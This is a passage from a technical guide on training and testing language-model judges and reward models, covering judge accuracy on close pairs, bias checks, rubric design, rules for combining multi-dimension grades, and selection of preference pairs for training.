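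Reinforcement learning can train a judge's reasoning without examples of good explanations. Huang and colleagues started with SFT on just 707 pairs, most of them difficult, with explanations written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the judge writes several explanations and verdicts for the same pair. A correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely. If three of four verdicts are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct verdict is 0.25 above average and the wrong one is 0.75 below.

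Huang and colleagues also had the judge rate how much better the winner was on a scale from 1 to 3, and added a term for this rating to the reward. With a small weight, the term raised a 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 89.5% to 90.5% but lowered a 7-billion-parameter judge's from 85.3% to 84.5%. With a larger weight, the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy fell to 74.8%. Training a judge to estimate how much better one response is can therefore make it worse at picking the better response.

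### FairJudge: training against bias and contradiction

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge with SFT, DPO and GRPO. The team built 16,000 training examples from existing records of judgments, adding a written grading guide and reasoning to each. In the SFT stage, the judge learned to apply whatever guide it received. For the DPO stage, the team changed features that should not affect the verdict, such as the order, length or formatting of the answers, and trained the judge to prefer judgments that stayed the same over those that shifted with the change. In the GRPO stage, the judge graded the answers separately and also compared them, earning a higher reward when its grades agreed with its comparison.

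The table shows how often each judge agreed with human labels on one test set, where a tie was also a possible verdict.

| Judge | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the base model | 69.6 |
| FairJudge-8B without SFT | 74.1 |
| FairJudge-8B without DPO | 75.7 |
| FairJudge-8B without GRPO | 74.5 |
| FairJudge-8B | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B), prompted | 64.8 |

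On a second test set, the prompted 72-billion-parameter model scored 79.6% and FairJudge 78.8%. FairJudge led by 4 points on a third test set, but that set came from the same process as its training data. FairJudge's separate grades matched its pairwise verdicts in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for the base model. This was the best result of the nine judges compared, but the grades and verdicts still disagreed in about a third of cases.

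FairJudge can also skip the reasoning and give only the verdict. On one consumer graphics card, this cut the time for 1,000 judgments from about 17 minutes to 79 seconds, and the team reports only a marginal loss of quality.

### Why strong answers are hard to rank

As the real difference between two answers shrinks, the judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose that a judge's score for each response is its true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, and the chance of ranking the pair correctly is

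p(correct) = Φ(gap / 0.71)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true gap of 2.75, like the judge margin between A and D in the introductory example, the chance is over 99.9%. It is 76% for a gap of 0.50 and only 56% for a gap of 0.10.

A small bias has the same effect. If the judge also adds 0.3 to the longer response's score and the longer response is worse, the judge still ranks the pair correctly more than 99.9% of the time at a gap of 2.75, but only 39% of the time at a gap of 0.10.

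Training a judge on obvious failures can bias it toward relying on length and formatting. If most rejected responses in the training data are short, cut off or badly formatted, the judge can label them correctly from these cues alone. The cues don't help it rank candidates that are all long and tidy.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives an extreme example from a related task, finding the step at which an AI agent made its mistake. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51% to nearly 100%. But the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points when the agent's written reasoning was made to stop at a different place, with the mistake left where it was. The same change lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judges had learned a pattern in the data that had little to do with the mistake.

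A developer can make such shortcuts less useful by choosing harder training pairs. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. Singh and colleagues took both responses in each pair from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, so the judge could not rely on recognising a model's style.

### Checking accuracy by gap, order and agreement with people

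Overall accuracy can hide poor results on close pairs, so a developer should group the test pairs by the gap between their human grades and report accuracy for each group. It also helps to let the judge declare a tie. In tests on search results, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that judges declared more ties as the two passages got closer in quality, and that even the weakest judge was right over 85% of the time when it picked a winner. The judges' stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong verdicts, so it can't replace measuring accuracy for each group.

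The next check for pairwise judges is to swap the order of the two responses. A judge that is right 70% of the time in each order could be right in both orders for 40% to 70% of pairs. A judge that always picks the first response scores 50% on a balanced test but 0% when it must be right in both orders. For this reason, Singh and colleagues report only the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders.

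A judge's agreement with people should be compared with a human annotator's, because people also disagree with each other. In *From Individual to Common* (Yin and Shi, 2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with human judgments 67.9% of the time on one chat benchmark, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator. Weaker judges can do much worse. On 1,600 summaries, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between quality estimates from a group of model judges and those from people. Leaving out judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters raised the correlation only to 0.41.

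### Splitting the test data and measuring how a judge ages

If a developer splits labelled pairs at random into training and test data, the same prompt can appear in both, as can responses from the same models. The test then measures how well the judge handles familiar material. To test the judge on new prompts and models, the developer should keep some prompts, and all responses from some of the models, out of training entirely.

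Singh and colleagues separated the two effects. They drew 20 solutions per problem from each of several models and divided the models into a weak, mostly older group and a strong, mostly newer one. On about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weak models solved 17% to 26% and the strong ones 42% to 50%. They trained one set of judges on pairs of responses from weak models and another on pairs from strong models, using GPT-4o's explanations. They then tested each judge on both kinds of responses, using problems from the training data and new ones. No judge graded responses from its own base model.

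The 24-billion-parameter judge trained with DPO on strong responses scored 79.1% on new solutions to familiar problems, but only 69.7% when the problems were also new. The next table shows DPO results for new problems only (% right in both orders).

| Judge's training data | Test responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | Weak models | 30.8 | 33.8 | 40.8 |
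| None (prompted) | Strong models | 27.8 | 29.1 | 38.0 |
| Weak models | Weak models | 39.4 | 56.4 | 68.6 |
| Weak models | Strong models | 33.9 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Strong models | Weak models | 39.6 | 57.2 | 66.3 |
| Strong models | Strong models | 40.9 | 59.2 | 69.7 |

Across three judges and three training methods, judges trained on weak models' responses always did worse on strong models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Only part of this drop can come from outdated training, because prompted models with no judge training also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points. With 2,500 pairs in each test, a difference of under about 3 points could be chance.

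Comparing judges on the same strong responses gives clearer evidence. Judges trained on strong responses scored higher in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and scored only slightly lower on the older models' responses. Newer training data produced smaller gains on general-knowledge questions, from 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Continuing to train the old judge on new responses takes less training than starting from scratch. Singh and colleagues recommend this as a balanced solution, but their results give it limited support. One more pass through the data raised accuracy on strong responses by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three judges, whereas training from scratch on strong responses raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. When a developer adds a newer model to the candidate pool, the safest course is to label a few hundred pairs of its responses, test the judge on them and retrain it if accuracy has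 dropped.

### When judges disagree but training still works

A judge's accuracy does not fully predict how well a model will do after training on the judge's choices. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models by using them to train the same Tülu 3 model with reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model or had learned from different prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks, and even for the best one, the rank correlation between reward models' scores and the results of training with them was only 0.37.

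Yin and Shi tested this on pairs of good responses with only subtle differences, which they made by having GPT-4o answer 10,000 open-ended prompts twice. Three other judges agreed with Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model, on only 53%, 58% and 63% of these pairs. Reward models agree with each other 80% to 90% of the time on ordinary preference data, where the gaps between responses are wide.

The team then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each judge's choices, using SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. All four versions raised their win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, from 37.7% to between 48.2% and 54.8%. The best result came from using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge, although it agreed least with Skywork-Reward.

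Control experiments show how much the labels contributed. The table gives the average of the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Preference labels | Pairs | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | – | 42.6 |
| Random | 10,000 | 46.4 |
| Skywork-Reward | 10,000 | 56.4 |
| ArmoRM, a second reward model | 10,000 | 54.7 |
| Skywork-Reward, smaller sample | about 6,000 | 52.1 |
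| ArmoRM, smaller sample | about 6,000 | 52.0 |
| Only pairs on which both agree | about 6,000 | 55.9 |
| The same pairs with labels reversed | about 6,000 | 36.6 |

Random labels gave about a quarter to a third of the gain from real ones, so some of the improvement did not come from the judges' choices. But reversing the labels made the model worse than it was before training, which means the judges' choices contained useful information.

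A simple calculation shows how judges can disagree so often and still be useful. If two judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree with probability A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The two reward models agreed on 63% of pairs. If their errors were independent, this would correspond to each being right about 76% of the time, and to both being right in p² / A = 91% of the cases where they agree, where p is each model's accuracy and A is the agreement rate. This would explain why 6,000 agreed pairs did nearly as well as 10,000 pairs from one judge. However, the errors are probably not independent, and open-ended prompts may have no single right answer.

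Requiring more judges to agree soon leaves too little data. With three judges, 4,000 pairs remained and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 52.2% to 50.8%. With four, 3,000 pairs remained and the score fell to 46.7%. For close pairs, a second judge is therefore worth adding, but a third or fourth helps only if the developer can generate more pairs. The experiment used small models and chat benchmarks scored by a language model, so it provides little evidence about correctness.

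### When a prompted model is good enough

A good prompted model now does as well as many fine-tuned judges on general criteria, and does better than most older fine-tuned judges. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on RewardBench, prompted GPT-4o scored 86.7%, while the fine-tuned judges JudgeLM-33B and Prometheus-7B scored 66.6% and 69.5%. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) also concludes that most specialised judges are too limited for general use. Fine-tuning a strong model can still help. Think-J raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 86.5% to 90.5%, ahead of every prompted model in the comparison, though those models date from 2024.

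More recent results depend on whether the judge has to check facts or reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast decision models, which return a verdict without written reasoning. On pairwise comparisons, the best of them matched GPT-5.6 with its reasoning turned off. An earlier version of one of the models had trailed the strongest judges by 9 to 20 points when it had to verify correctness. Giving the fast models a reference response for each prompt brought them level with judges that reason, at a small fraction of the cost.

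Prompted judges still differ on borderline cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale on a task of classifying responses. The combinations averaged 96.5% accuracy, but switching the model changed 36.5% of the verdicts on ambiguous items.

A newer model is not always a better judge either. In *RankJudge* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged conversations substantially better than Opus 4.7, and none of four rewritten prompts closed the gap. A sensible first step is therefore to test several prompted models on a few hundred close pairs with human labels. Fine-tuning is worth the effort if none of them is accurate enough, if the criteria are too specialised to explain in a prompt, or if there are enough responses that a small judge would save more than it costs to train and update.

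## Grading on several dimensions and combining the grades

Once a judge has passed its tests, the developer has to choose what it will grade. If the judge gives one overall grade, it determines how much a factual error counts compared with, say, a missed word limit. With a separate grade for each dimension, the developer sets those weights in a rule for combining the grades. Separate grades also require several times as many judge requests, which is worthwhile only if the dimensions measure different things.

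### Writing a rubric for each dimension

A rubric is a written description of what each grade means. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Apertus 1.5, includes the four rubrics its judge used. The rubrics come from Melikidze and colleagues and cover the same dimensions as UltraFeedback. The table summarises three of the five grades.

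| Dimension | Grade 1 | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Irrelevant to the request | Meets the goal or the restrictions but not both, or deviates slightly from both | Meets every requirement |
| Truthfulness | Entirely unreliable | Truthful overall, but partly misleading | Nothing false or invented |
| Honesty | Confident and entirely wrong | Declines to answer, or is confident with minor errors | Correct and confident, or precise about its doubts |
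| Helpfulness | Serious errors, however much information it gives | Accurate and useful | Accurate and in-depth |

These rubrics overlap. A factual error can lower the grades for truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, because all three rubrics include correctness. Ignoring the instructions can also lower the truthfulness grade, because its rubric classes content that departs from the instructions as a kind of hallucination. A plain average of the four grades therefore gives correctness more weight than it appears to.

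*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses model judges, has four rules for rubric items. Each item should be clear, test exactly one thing, be measurable, and not depend on the other items. The helpfulness rubric above breaks the second rule because it covers correctness, clarity, depth and brevity in one grade.

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates the dimensions more carefully. Its judge grades emotional-support conversations on practical help and on emotional quality. Advice that comes too early lowers only the emotional grade, so a useful but badly timed suggestion is not marked down on practical help. The instructions for grading practical help also include three sample answers with approximate grades (0.15, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), because without them the judge gave most answers similar grades.

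### Why each dimension gets its own request

People who rate several qualities at once often let a good impression of one raise their ratings of the others. Psychologists call this the halo effect. To avoid it, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) sends the judge one criterion at a time in its main tests.

*Multi-Crit* (2025) compares the two approaches for judges that handle images as well as text. The judge compared two responses on several criteria, either in separate requests or in a single one. GPT-4o did clearly worse on every measure with the single request, even though that request included an instruction not to let one criterion influence another.

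Separate requests may not remove the halo effect entirely, because the judge still reads the whole response each time and an impressive style can influence every grade. The effect is also hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things, so even a perfect judge's grades for different qualities would correlate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimates the correlation that remains in essay grades after allowing for this, which averaged 0.26 across 12 model judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For the same human raters, the estimate was 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 in another, so figures from studies with different methods are not comparable.

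Four dimensions mean four requests per response. For the 6.2 million responses that the Apertus team graded, this came to about 25 million requests.

### Reading a finer grade from the judge's probabilities

Whole-number grades produce many ties, especially when most responses get a 4 or a 5. A developer who can see the judge's token probabilities can get a finer grade from the same request. The Apertus judge writes a single token, which must be a digit from 1 to 5. Before it writes the digit, it assigns a probability p(k) to each rating k, and the grade is the expected rating:

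grade = Σ k · p(k), summed over k = 1 … 5

If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings 3, 4 and 5, the grade is the expected rating, 0.3 + 1.2 + 3.0 = 4.5. A response with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 for ratings 4 and 5 gets a higher grade, 4.95. The judge would have written a 5 for both responses, because 5 is the most likely rating for each.

The five probabilities have to add up to one. If the judge gives 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48 to the digits 3, 4 and 5 and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens, dividing the three digits' probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives the probabilities in the example.

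Very different judgments can have the same expected rating. A probability of 0.125 for rating 1, a complete failure, and 0.875 for rating 5 also gives 4.5. Storing all five probabilities allows such cases to be found later. With this method, the judge also can't reason before giving a grade, which can matter when it has to check a calculation or a proof.

### How the combination rule can reverse the order

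Suppose that a prompt asks for an explanation in under 100 words. Response E explains the subject very well but takes 130 words. Response F keeps to the limit but has less detail and a small inaccuracy. With invented grades, the result might be:

| Response | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Five common rules treat this pair differently:

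| Rule | E | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 4.50 | 4.25 | E is better |
| Weighted mean, instruction following counted twice | 4.20 | 4.40 | F is better |
| Plain mean, but instruction following must be at least 4 | Excluded | 4.25 | F is better |
| Lowest grade | 3 | 4 | F is better |
| Keep the pair only if all dimensions agree | Higher on 3 | Higher on 1 | Pair dropped |

The plain mean is the simplest rule, and it reduces the effect of random grading errors. If four grades have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.25. Averaging helps much less if the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, the standard deviation is 0.5 × √((1 + 3 × 0.7) / 4) = 0.44.

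A weighted mean multiplies each grade by a weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights. The right weights depend on the prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) recommends weighting correct reasoning above creativity for mathematics, and appropriate refusal above detail for safety. Weights should also reflect how reliably the judge grades each dimension, because a high weight on an unreliable dimension mostly adds noise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found reliabilities of 0.34 to 0.53 for the understandability of chat responses, well below the usual threshold of 0.7, while other criteria on the same data reached 0.70 to 0.87.

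A minimum grade on one dimension suits requirements that other strengths can't make up for, such as safety or a strict output format. The LLM-jp-4 developers were even stricter with their reference responses, requiring full marks on every criterion. The drawback of a minimum is that a small grading error can decide whether a response close to it is kept. If a response deserves a 4.3, the minimum is 4 and the grading error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the rule wrongly excludes the response 27% of the time.

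### Selecting on the lowest grade

Tu and colleagues ranked responses by their weakest dimension, because an average lets a model improve on the easiest dimension and neglect the rest. In emotional support, for example, a model can learn to sound warm without giving any real help. They treat the mean and the lowest grade as two ends of one family, the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₘᵖ) / m)^(1/p)

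where s₁ to sₘ are the grades on m dimensions. With p = 1 this is the plain mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest grade. Response E leads F by 4.50 to 4.25 at p = 1 and by 4.29 to 4.21 at p = −1. At p = −2, F is ahead by 4.19 to 4.16. A developer can therefore penalise a weak dimension without ignoring all the others.

Tu and colleagues ranked responses by their lowest grade. For each turn in a conversation, a model wrote eight candidate responses, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge graded each from 0 to 1 on two dimensions. The team labeled the response with the highest minimum grade as chosen and the one with the lowest minimum as rejected, breaking ties by the sum of the two grades. They dropped pairs whose minimums differed by less than 0.25 and trained with DPO on the rest.

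On 406 turns from new emotional-support conversations, the model's average grade for practical help rose from 0.53 to 0.72, and its average grade for emotional quality rose from 0.47 to 0.71. The lower of each response's two grades rose from 0.37 to 0.64 on average. In price negotiations, where the starting model was already fairly balanced, this average rose only from 0.58 to 0.66.

These results do not show that the lowest grade is a better rule than the mean, because the team did not train a model on pairs selected by the mean. The same judge selected the training pairs and graded the final models, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

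The lowest grade is also more sensitive to random errors than the mean, because a single mistaken grade can decide the outcome. If four dimensions all deserve a 4 and each grade has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest grade has a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the mean.

### Keeping pairs on which the dimensions agree

Another approach is to drop disputed pairs. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; earlier version titled *Beyond Single*) reports conflicts between dimensions in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback pairs. It presents a score, preference divergence, for choosing which pairs to keep.

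In their setting, each pair has a label on only one dimension k. They assume that the model should maximise the average of κ rewards, one per dimension. With DPO's formula for the reward, the gaps between the chosen and rejected responses on all dimensions then add up to κ times the implicit margin M. The gap on dimension k is therefore κM minus the gaps on the other dimensions, and the loss for the pair is

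loss = −log σ(κM + PD), with PD = −Σ gap(j), summed over all dimensions j other than k

PD, the preference divergence, is negative when the other dimensions favour the same response as the label and positive when they favour the other response. Instead of training with this loss, Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs with the most negative PD and trained on them with ordinary DPO.

The gaps on the other dimensions are unknown, so the team estimated them in three steps:

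1. Train a small reward model for each dimension on the pairs labelled for that dimension. Balanced sampling and a length penalty keep it from simply favouring longer responses.
2. Use each reward model to estimate the gap on pairs from the other dimensions.
3. Put the gaps on a common scale from −1 to 1 and add them up.

For example, a pair labelled for helpfulness might have estimated gaps of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 on the other three dimensions, which gives a PD of −1.1. A pair with gaps of 0.1 on all three has a PD of −0.3. The first pair would be kept before the second, although every dimension agrees only in the second. Selecting by PD therefore favours large gaps as well as agreement.

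The table shows the length-corrected win rates (%) of Llama-3.1-8B against GPT-4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. The selection methods kept 30% of the pairs from UltraFeedback and 50% of those from HelpSteer, a dataset graded on five dimensions.

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| None (model after SFT) | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| All, labelled by an overall preference | 20.0 | 10.0 |
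| All, labelled by the mean of the grades | 22.2 | 9.6 |
| All, each labelled on one dimension | 21.1 | 10.0 |
| Random selection | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Selection with one general reward model | 23.3 | 10.5 |
| PD from the dataset's own grades | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| PD from estimated gaps | 26.1 | 12.1 |

PD selection gave the best results on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, selection and training together took 18.6 GPU hours, compared with 33.6 for training on all pairs. Selecting with one general reward model did worse than PD selection by 2.8 and 1.7 points, which suggests that grading on separate dimensions helped. Training on the pairs with the highest PD made the model worse than it was before DPO.

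The advantage of PD selection grew when the team built datasets with more conflicts. When 30% of pairs had conflicts, training on all the pairs gave 16.4%, and PD selection gave 24.7%. The method also worked in a live-shopping application at Taobao, where a model trained on the best half of the pairs beat one trained on all of them.

Other studies found that removing conflicting pairs, where the rewards disagree about which response is better, does harm. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a dataset in which two rewards always agree contains no examples of a trade-off between them. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) tested three models on three datasets, and excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations.

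The difference probably comes from what the conflicts represent. Zhang and colleagues assume that most of them are labelling errors, and they measured overall quality with a chat benchmark. The 2026 study measured rewards on each objective separately, where the model benefits from seeing how one objective affects another. With E and F, dropping the pair would remove the kind of example a model learns from to respect a word limit. Dropping conflicts makes sense when grades on the dimensions should normally agree. For real trade-offs, such as helpfulness against safety, it is better to keep the pair and use a weight or a minimum to rank the responses.

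### Whether several dimensions add information

If the dimensions nearly always rise and fall together, grading one of them is enough. Xu, Turki and colleagues tested this on 60,829 prompts, each with responses from a pool of 30 models. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model had graded every response on all four dimensions.

The raw grades correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but these figures are misleading. A hard prompt lowers all four grades and a strong model raises them all, so the grades would correlate even if the dimensions had little else in common. The team therefore adjusted each grade on each dimension:

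adjusted grade = grade − prompt mean − model mean + overall mean

Suppose a response gets 4.0 for truthfulness. If the mean truthfulness grade is 3.5 for that prompt, 4.2 for that model and 3.8 overall, the adjusted grade is 4.0 − 3.5 − 4.2 + 3.8 = 0.1. The response is slightly more truthful than expected for that prompt and model.

After this adjustment, the correlations were still 0.64 to 0.75. The team then used each dimension alone to pick the better response on three benchmarks for judges. The table shows the accuracy (%) on each benchmark and on two subsets.

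| Benchmark | Helpfulness | Honesty | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 77.5 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| RM-Bench | 79.3 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 81.6 |
| RewardBench 2, staying on topic | 87.5 | 79.2 | 86.9 | 76.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 67.9 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 80.4 |

The four dimensions' average scores across the three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. The team concluded that one dimension could safely replace all four and used only helpfulness in a later training stage.

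The two subsets make that conclusion less certain. Truthfulness was 12.5 points better than helpfulness on RM-Bench's hard pairs, which test whether a judge looks past style, and 11.3 points worse at recognising responses that stay on topic. The dimensions reach similar averages but make different mistakes, so combining them could help. The team did not report the accuracy of the mean of all four, so we can't tell from the benchmarks whether it does. Even with a correlation of 0.70, two dimensions would put two random responses in opposite orders about 25% of the time if the adjusted grades were normally distributed.

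Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, found a large benefit from judging criteria separately. Their method picks the best of several answers while a model is in use rather than for training, but the selection problem is the same. A model writes eight solutions, which are compared in a knockout tournament. In each match, a judge compares two solutions on five criteria, with a separate request for each criterion and each order of presenting the solutions. The solution that wins more criteria advances.

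To test whether the criteria mattered, Guan and Du ran the same tournament but asked the judge only which solution was better, either once or five times per match. They also tested the five criteria without comparisons, having the judge approve or reject each solution on its own. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the selected answers when GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them.

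| Task | Five criteria | General question, once | General question, five times | Five criteria, approve or reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 82.7 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 39.8 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 36.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.0 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Legal chess moves | 70.0 | 59.3 | 61.7 | 62.0 |

Judging solutions on five criteria beat taking five general votes by 4 to 13 points with the same number of requests. Even approving or rejecting solutions one at a time on five criteria did better than five general comparisons. Both results also held on all four tasks when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, with five criteria beating five general votes by 2 to 6 points.

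Asking the judge the same question repeatedly helps little if it makes the same mistake each time. If five votes are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when all five votes are always the same. Grading on different criteria makes the judge check for different faults, so its errors overlap less.

These results are compatible with the Apertus measurement because the Apertus team compared single dimensions with each other, while Guan and Du compared a combination of criteria with repeated general judgments. The Apertus rubrics describe overlapping qualities, whereas the tournament judge's instructions for mathematics include looking for mistakes, checking units and testing unusual cases. Most of these are different ways to check whether a solution is correct, so the gain may come from more varied checking rather than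 from measuring more qualities.

How much the choice of dimension matters also depends on the responses being compared. The Apertus measurement covers 30 models of very different strength, and when one response is much better than another, grading on almost any dimension will identify the better one. The tournaments compare solutions from a single model, which are likely to be closer in quality. The four Apertus dimensions were within 0.6 points of each other on RM-Bench's pairs of normal difficulty, compared with 12.5 points on the hard pairs.

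The overlap between dimensions also depends on the task and the grader. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) used two reward models, one for each objective. On summaries, the two models ordered pairs the same way only about as often as chance, and on dialogue they systematically disagreed. High correlations among one judge's grades therefore do not prove that the underlying qualities are the same.

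The human-labelled close pairs from the judge's earlier tests can also show whether grading on several dimensions helps. If the mean grade is no more accurate on them than the best single dimension, grading only that dimension cuts the number of requests to a quarter. If the mean is less accurate, one of the rubrics probably needs rewriting, and the best place to look for the problem is in the pairs on which the dimensions disagree.

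## Turning grades into reference responses, pairs and ranked lists

Grading gives every response an overall score, but training needs reference responses, preference pairs or ranked lists. A selection rule is the procedure that turns the scores into one of these. The following example has five responses to one prompt, with invented grades from 1 to 5:

| Response | Accuracy | Instruction following | Clarity | Helpfulness | Overall score (mean) |
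|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.65 |
| B | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.60 |
| C | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.40 |
| D | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.00 |
| E | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.50 |

Five common rules give different results:

| Rule | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top response | Keep the response with the highest score | A |
| Max-min selection | Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one | A over E |
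| Best against a random other | Pair the highest-scoring response with one of the others at random | A over B, C, D or E, with a 25% chance of each |
| Minimum margin | Compare all responses and keep every pair with a judge margin of at least 0.5 | A over D, A over E, B over D, B over E, C over E, D over E |
| Ranked list | Sort all responses and merge neighbours less than 0.1 apart | A and B together, then C, D, E |

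### Keeping the top response

The top response becomes a reference response for SFT. This rule discards the other four responses and any record of how close they came. The judge can't reliably rank responses as close as A and B, but picking the wrong one does little harm in SFT because both are good.

A developer can also keep several of the best responses. *OPD Before RL* (2026) tested this by having a model write eight responses to each of 4,500 health-related prompts, then comparing SFT on the best four, the worst four and a random four. The best four gave a small advantage at first, but after 300 steps of subsequent reinforcement learning, the best and worst four led to similar scores. The model could see the grading guide while it wrote, so even its worst responses may have been fairly good.

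The top response is only the best one available, and it may still be bad. If all five scores in the example were 1.5 points lower, A would have 3.15 and every margin would be the same. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, describe the problem by splitting each score into two parts:

score = level shared by all candidates + the candidate's own part

Any comparison among the candidates' scores, such as subtracting one from another, removes the level they share. In a document search task, the gap between the two highest scores was a better indicator than the top score alone of whether the top document was the right one. But when researchers hid relevant documents from some searches, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that no right document was left. Selection therefore needs a minimum score for the chosen response in addition to any rule about margins.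 The LLM-jp-4 developers used both for their preference pairs.

### Choosing one pair per prompt

Max-min selection gives the widest margin between any two candidates, 2.15 in the example. It discards B, C and D, so the model gets no examples of the difference between a good response and a slightly better one.

The judge has to grade every candidate to find the best and the worst. Each response takes four requests, one per dimension, so the 30 models in Melikidze and colleagues' pool require 120 requests per prompt. Pairing the best response with a randomly chosen one, as in UltraFeedback, takes 16 requests if the prompt has only four responses. Grading only two random responses takes 8.

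UltraFeedback's rule guarantees a relatively good chosen response but not a wide margin. In the example, the four possible margins are 0.05, 0.25, 0.65 and 2.15, which average 0.78. Two responses drawn at random have a higher average margin, 0.98, because the weak response E is in four of the ten possible pairs but in only one of the four that include A. However, the chosen response in a random pair can be D, the second-worst of the five.

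### Keeping every pair above a minimum margin

A minimum margin of 0.5 keeps six of the ten pairs in the example. E is the rejected response in four of them, so training on this prompt mostly teaches the model to avoid E's faults. D is rejected in the other two, but it is chosen over E despite D's accuracy grade of 3.1. Requiring an accuracy grade of at least 4.0 for the chosen response removes that pair and leaves five.

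This rule also changes how much each prompt counts. Five responses give up to ten pairs and 30 responses give up to 435, but a prompt whose responses all score within 0.4 of each other gives none. Without a limit on pairs per prompt, prompts on which some models fail badly can dominate the training data.

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, instead uses a single threshold that the chosen response must score above and the rejected one below. With a threshold of 4.2, the example would again give six pairs, but C over D would replace D over E. The threshold prevents a poor response from being chosen, but it doesn't guarantee a clear difference between the two responses. Scores of 4.21 and 4.19 would form a pair, so the threshold works best with a minimum margin.

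If the judge gives labels such as "correct" and "incorrect" instead of numbers, a developer can compare the dimensions in order of importance. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, did this for answers to legal questions. Four models answered 100 questions, each with six different sets of retrieved documents. If the documents contained the answer, the first difference between two responses decided the pair, in this order:

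1. whether the response attempts an answer
2. whether the documents support it
3. whether it is correct
4. whether it is complete

If the documents did not contain the answer, the team ranked a response that declined to answer above one that attempted an answer, and considered nothing else. Dropping ties reduced 3,600 comparisons to 1,220 pairs. When three other judges labelled the same responses, their labels gave the same winner for 91.7% of the pairs, the opposite winner for 1.2%, and a tie for the rest.

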